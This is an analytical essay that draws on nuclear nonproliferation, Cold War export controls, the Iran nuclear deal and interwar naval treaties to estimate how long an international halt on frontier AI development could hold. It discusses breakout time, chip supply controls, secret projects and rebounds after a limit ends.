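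The slowdown began around the time governments introduced controls. The treaty took effect in 1970, and after India's test the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to coordinate their rules. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, credits the United States and the Soviet Union with blocking a route to the bomb by stopping suppliers from competing for customers. This is an encouraging precedent for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because those two superpowers were also rivals. Gheorghe warns that the conditions that made this possible may be eroding. SIPRI also describes the regime as weakening, and notes that three treaty review conferences in a row have ended without an agreed final document.

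Hymans instead blames the slower pace of later projects on political leaders in states with weak institutions, who interfered with their scientists and undermined their professionalism. Most of these projects began in countries that already had years of experience with research reactors. The strongest industrial powers mostly went first, so later projects would probably have been slower even without controls. Israel also attacked some later projects, bombing a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007. Iraq resumed its efforts after the attack, while Syria's project seems to have ended.

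If Hymans is right, a hidden AI project in a badly governed country could be much slower than its number of chips implies. The duration formula leaves out management, so it would underestimate how long a halt holds against such a project. But the countries best placed to evade an AI halt are the United States and China, which already have many skilled AI researchers and companies that manage them well. Their projects would have more in common with the early nuclear projects than with Libya's, which Libya gave up after 33 years.

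### The centrifuge

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that controls on technology can no longer stop the spread of nuclear weapons. One way to make a bomb is to enrich uranium, raising its share of the rare isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp on how much easier this became. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s engineers could use gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. With these, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost only $20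 million.

The centrifuge cut the number of people needed to enrich uranium, much as better training methods cut the compute needed to train a dangerous AI system. The number fell from 12,000 at Oak Ridge to about 40 in twenty years, a 300-fold reduction, which is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 33% a year. This exaggerates the improvement, because Oak Ridge could make far more than one bomb's worth of uranium a year. Even this exaggerated rate is slower than the 50% a year that Rahman assumes for AI under a research ban. At 50% a year, the compute needed for a dangerous system would fall 300-fold in 14 years. At the threefold yearly rate, it would take a little over five.

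American officials saw early that gas centrifuges could help nuclear weapons spread. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk* (2012) publishes once-secret studies by Union Carbide, a contractor to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, that estimated how long different kinds of country would need to produce bomb-grade uranium with centrifuges.

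| Type of country | Estimate in 1960 | Estimate in 1964, working alone | Estimate in 1964, with knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Not possible | 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

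The 1964 estimates were that keeping American research secret would delay the technology's spread by two or three years. They are some of the only evidence on what a ban on publishing research might achieve, but they are engineers' forecasts, not measurements.

Centrifuge designs were already spreading. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, described a simple and reliable design in an unclassified report for the University of Virginia in 1960. The head of Iraq's centrifuge programme later said he got his copy from an Italian on the report's original mailing list. In the mid-1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole blueprints from a Dutch plant. Pakistan used them to build a secret enrichment plant, and Khan later supplied Iran and North Korea with centrifuge technology. Iran's centrifuge programme stayed largely secret until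 2002.

Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and concluded that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He found that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technology, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

Kemp writes mostly about the ability to enrich uranium and Hymans about finished bombs, so they disagree less than they seem to. Kemp agrees that a country has to know how to run a research programme, and he thinks the lack of this skill held back Libya and possibly Iraq. He also notes that most countries with centrifuges chose not to build weapons, because they valued their ties with other countries or accepted the norm against the bomb. By his account, the technical barrier had gone by the late 1980s. Only Pakistan and North Korea have joined the nuclear states since then.

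The nuclear record therefore gives some support to the hope that norms could prolong an AI halt after chip controls weakened. But a country can give up the bomb without losing much commercially, whereas AI research could make it richer. Someone might also build a dangerous AI system by accident, not realising how close they were, which a government could hardly do with a bomb.

### Controls on computers and missiles

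There are fewer figures for other regimes. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted strategic exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee, CoCom. At the 1963 press conference, a reporter told Kennedy that the four main Western European allies had quadrupled their trade with the Soviet Union in eight years. Kennedy replied that there was always pressure to weaken the list of restricted goods, but that NATO countries had generally observed it.

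Computers give a rough measure of how far the Soviet bloc lagged under CoCom. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and Soviet bloc factories were making compatible machines by about 1972, when IBM had moved on to its next generation. Weak Soviet industry probably accounts for part of the lag, so eight years is an upper limit on the delay the controls caused in this case.

An eight-year hardware lag would help an AI halt less than its length suggests. If price-performance improves 40% a year, a project that can buy only eight-year-old technology gets about a fifteenth of the computing speed for its money. Improvements in training methods would make up for that gap in about two and a half years if efficiency tripled annually, and in under seven years if it grew 50% a year.

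The Missile Technology Control Regime dates from 1987, when seven industrial countries agreed to restrict exports of long-range missiles and their parts. India's space programme shows how long a denial of technology can last. In 1993, under American pressure, Russia backed out of a deal to share with India the technology for rocket engines that burn supercooled hydrogen and oxygen. India first successfully flew its own engine of this kind in January 2014, more than twenty years later. Russia sold India some finished engines, which made the work less urgent, so the controls may not explain all of the delay.

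The regime did much less to stop countries that had another supplier. North Korea never joined, and in 1998 both Iran and Pakistan tested medium-range missiles based on a North Korean design. MIRI worries about a similar case, in which an outsider with its own hardware or better methods helps others get around the agreement.

Treaty members can also cheat for a long time. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, but secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Western governments suspected a violation but learned its scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. The convention had no inspectors, so an AI agreement with inspections should do better. Still, the Soviet programme involved thousands of people and stayed mostly hidden for fourteen years, which is a reason to doubt that intelligence agencies would quickly find a secret AI project in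 a large, closed country.

### The Iran deal and a breakout target for AI

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran defined breakout time as the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. American officials put this at two to three months before the deal and wanted at least a year. Iran agreed to use only about 5,000 centrifuges for enrichment, to enrich uranium to less than 4%, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Turning the uranium into a weapon would have taken more time, so a year was a cautious estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb.

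The deal took effect in January 2016, and the United States left it in May 2018, after 28 months. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. In February 2023 an American defence official put the breakout time at about 12 days. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and United Nations sanctions returned that September. In June 2026 Global Issues' *Amid Rising Military Tension in War Zones, World’s Nuclear Powers are Modernizing* (2026) listed the United States and Iran among the countries in conflict. SIPRI did not count Iran as nuclear-armed that month, 41 years after the date Hymans gives for the start of its project.

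The limits seem to have worked while both sides kept to them. The deal failed because a leading member left, and a long breakout time does not prevent that. It did give other governments time to respond, but they were slow to do so. More than two years passed between the 12-day estimate and the bombing.

The forum proposal of September 2026 applies the same idea to AI. It would limit AI to a level from which a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to build a dangerous system, meaning an AI that can improve itself without human help or one that enables attacks with biological weapons. The target is longer than Iran's because AI progress is harder to predict than enrichment.

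Breakout time depends on both the permitted models and the permitted number of chips, so an authority could trade one against the other. In the author's example, a halt that allowed GPT-6 might have the same breakout time as one that allowed twice as many chips but only a somewhat weaker model. If someone leaked a better training method, the authority might order developers to delete the strongest permitted model. If someone released a model above the limit, the authority would reduce the number of chips that anyone could hold.

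The paper estimates that AI is one to two years from full self-improvement at the current pace, and that openly available models are six to eight months behind the best private ones. Deleting every model stronger than the open ones would therefore raise the breakout time to only 1.5 to 2.7 years at that pace. To meet the target, the halt would also have to slow a rule-breaker by limiting its chips and its access to new methods.

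A halt enforced through control of chips looks feasible against a secret project, which would have far fewer chips than today's AI companies. It would be much harder to enforce against a government that expelled the inspectors and took over the data centres on its own territory. The Iran deal limited the number of working centrifuges for this reason, and an AI agreement with the same aim would probably have to limit the number of working chips, including those in monitored sites.

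### Whether progress rebounds after a limit ends

Limits can also fail if progress builds up during a halt and developers quickly catch up afterward, making the delay much shorter than the halt. The naval treaties between the world wars are one test of this. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, and the limits lasted until the end of 1936. They largely stopped the building of new battleship fleets, but the United States found ways to get more performance out of the permitted weight, Britain used a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left.

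In an online discussion of possible precedents for an AI pause, one participant argued that a large rebound followed the naval treaties. The American navy entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and one small one. Counting a small carrier as 30% of a large one, its carrier strength grew more than eightfold by 1945. Aircraft had kept improving during the treaty years, so the new ships were more useful than earlier ones would have been. The participant expected chips, robots and supporting software to keep improving during an AI pause too, so that developers could use them all when it ended.

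This is weak evidence of a rebound. The growth came almost entirely during a war that the United States entered five years after the limits ended. A naval historian in the discussion said that without the war, the navy would not have had more than 30 large carriers in 1945, with or without the treaties. The data on total tonnage also mix warships with support vessels and may be wrong by a factor of two or more. The person who started the discussion looked for rebounds in other technologies and concluded that they are uncommon. The clearest partial example was the land speed record.

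Even the participant who expected a rebound did not think that progress would overtake where it would have been without the pause.

For AI, the size of a rebound depends on whether the supply of chips keeps growing. If it tripled every year for five years while training runs stayed at a fixed size, companies would have 243 times as many chips when the halt ended. If it grew 1.8-fold a year, which could happen without new chip designs, they would have 19 times as many. A five-year halt would delay AI by about two and a half years if compute and better methods each account for half of normal progress, the halt stops all work on methods, and companies can use the accumulated chips at once. Capping chip production, as MIRI's draft would allow, would make the delay longer.

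### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

The most important difference is that enriched uranium does not become more powerful each year. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of the key isotope in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb, and the physics of fission keeps the true amount from falling very far. If the requirement had fallen threefold a year since 1970, as the compute needed for a given AI capability may do, less than half a gram would have been enough by 1980. If it had fallen by a factor of 1.5 a year, about 430 grams would have been enough. Inspectors would have had little chance of finding such amounts, even if every government had cooperated. Kemp stresses that the technology for making nuclear weapons stayed the same while countries became better at using it.

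A strong AI model can also help its owners build a stronger one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not make it easier to enrich the other half.

Software spreads more easily than nuclear technology. Khan's blueprints saved Pakistan years of research, but Pakistan still had to buy parts, build the centrifuges and learn to run them, and it took 18 years to get a bomb after deciding to build one. Someone who steals the weights of a dangerous AI model needs only the chips to run it. Better training methods fall in between, because a project that learns of one still has to do the training. The time nuclear projects spent on engineering is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI project would take once it had the right methods.

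The supply chain for AI chips is easier to control than the one for uranium centrifuges. Centrifuges need special steel, carbon fibre and control systems, but the West, China and Russia each have at least one supplier for most of these parts. ASML is the sole maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which are needed to produce leading-edge chips, and it makes only about 60 a year. The German company Carl Zeiss is the only supplier of their optics. Governments could halt the production of leading-edge chips by controlling a single company, which was never possible for enriched uranium.

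This advantage applies only to new chips. Iran had no bomb when it accepted limits on its centrifuges, and inspectors already knew its main enrichment sites. An AI halt would begin with tens of millions of chips already in use.
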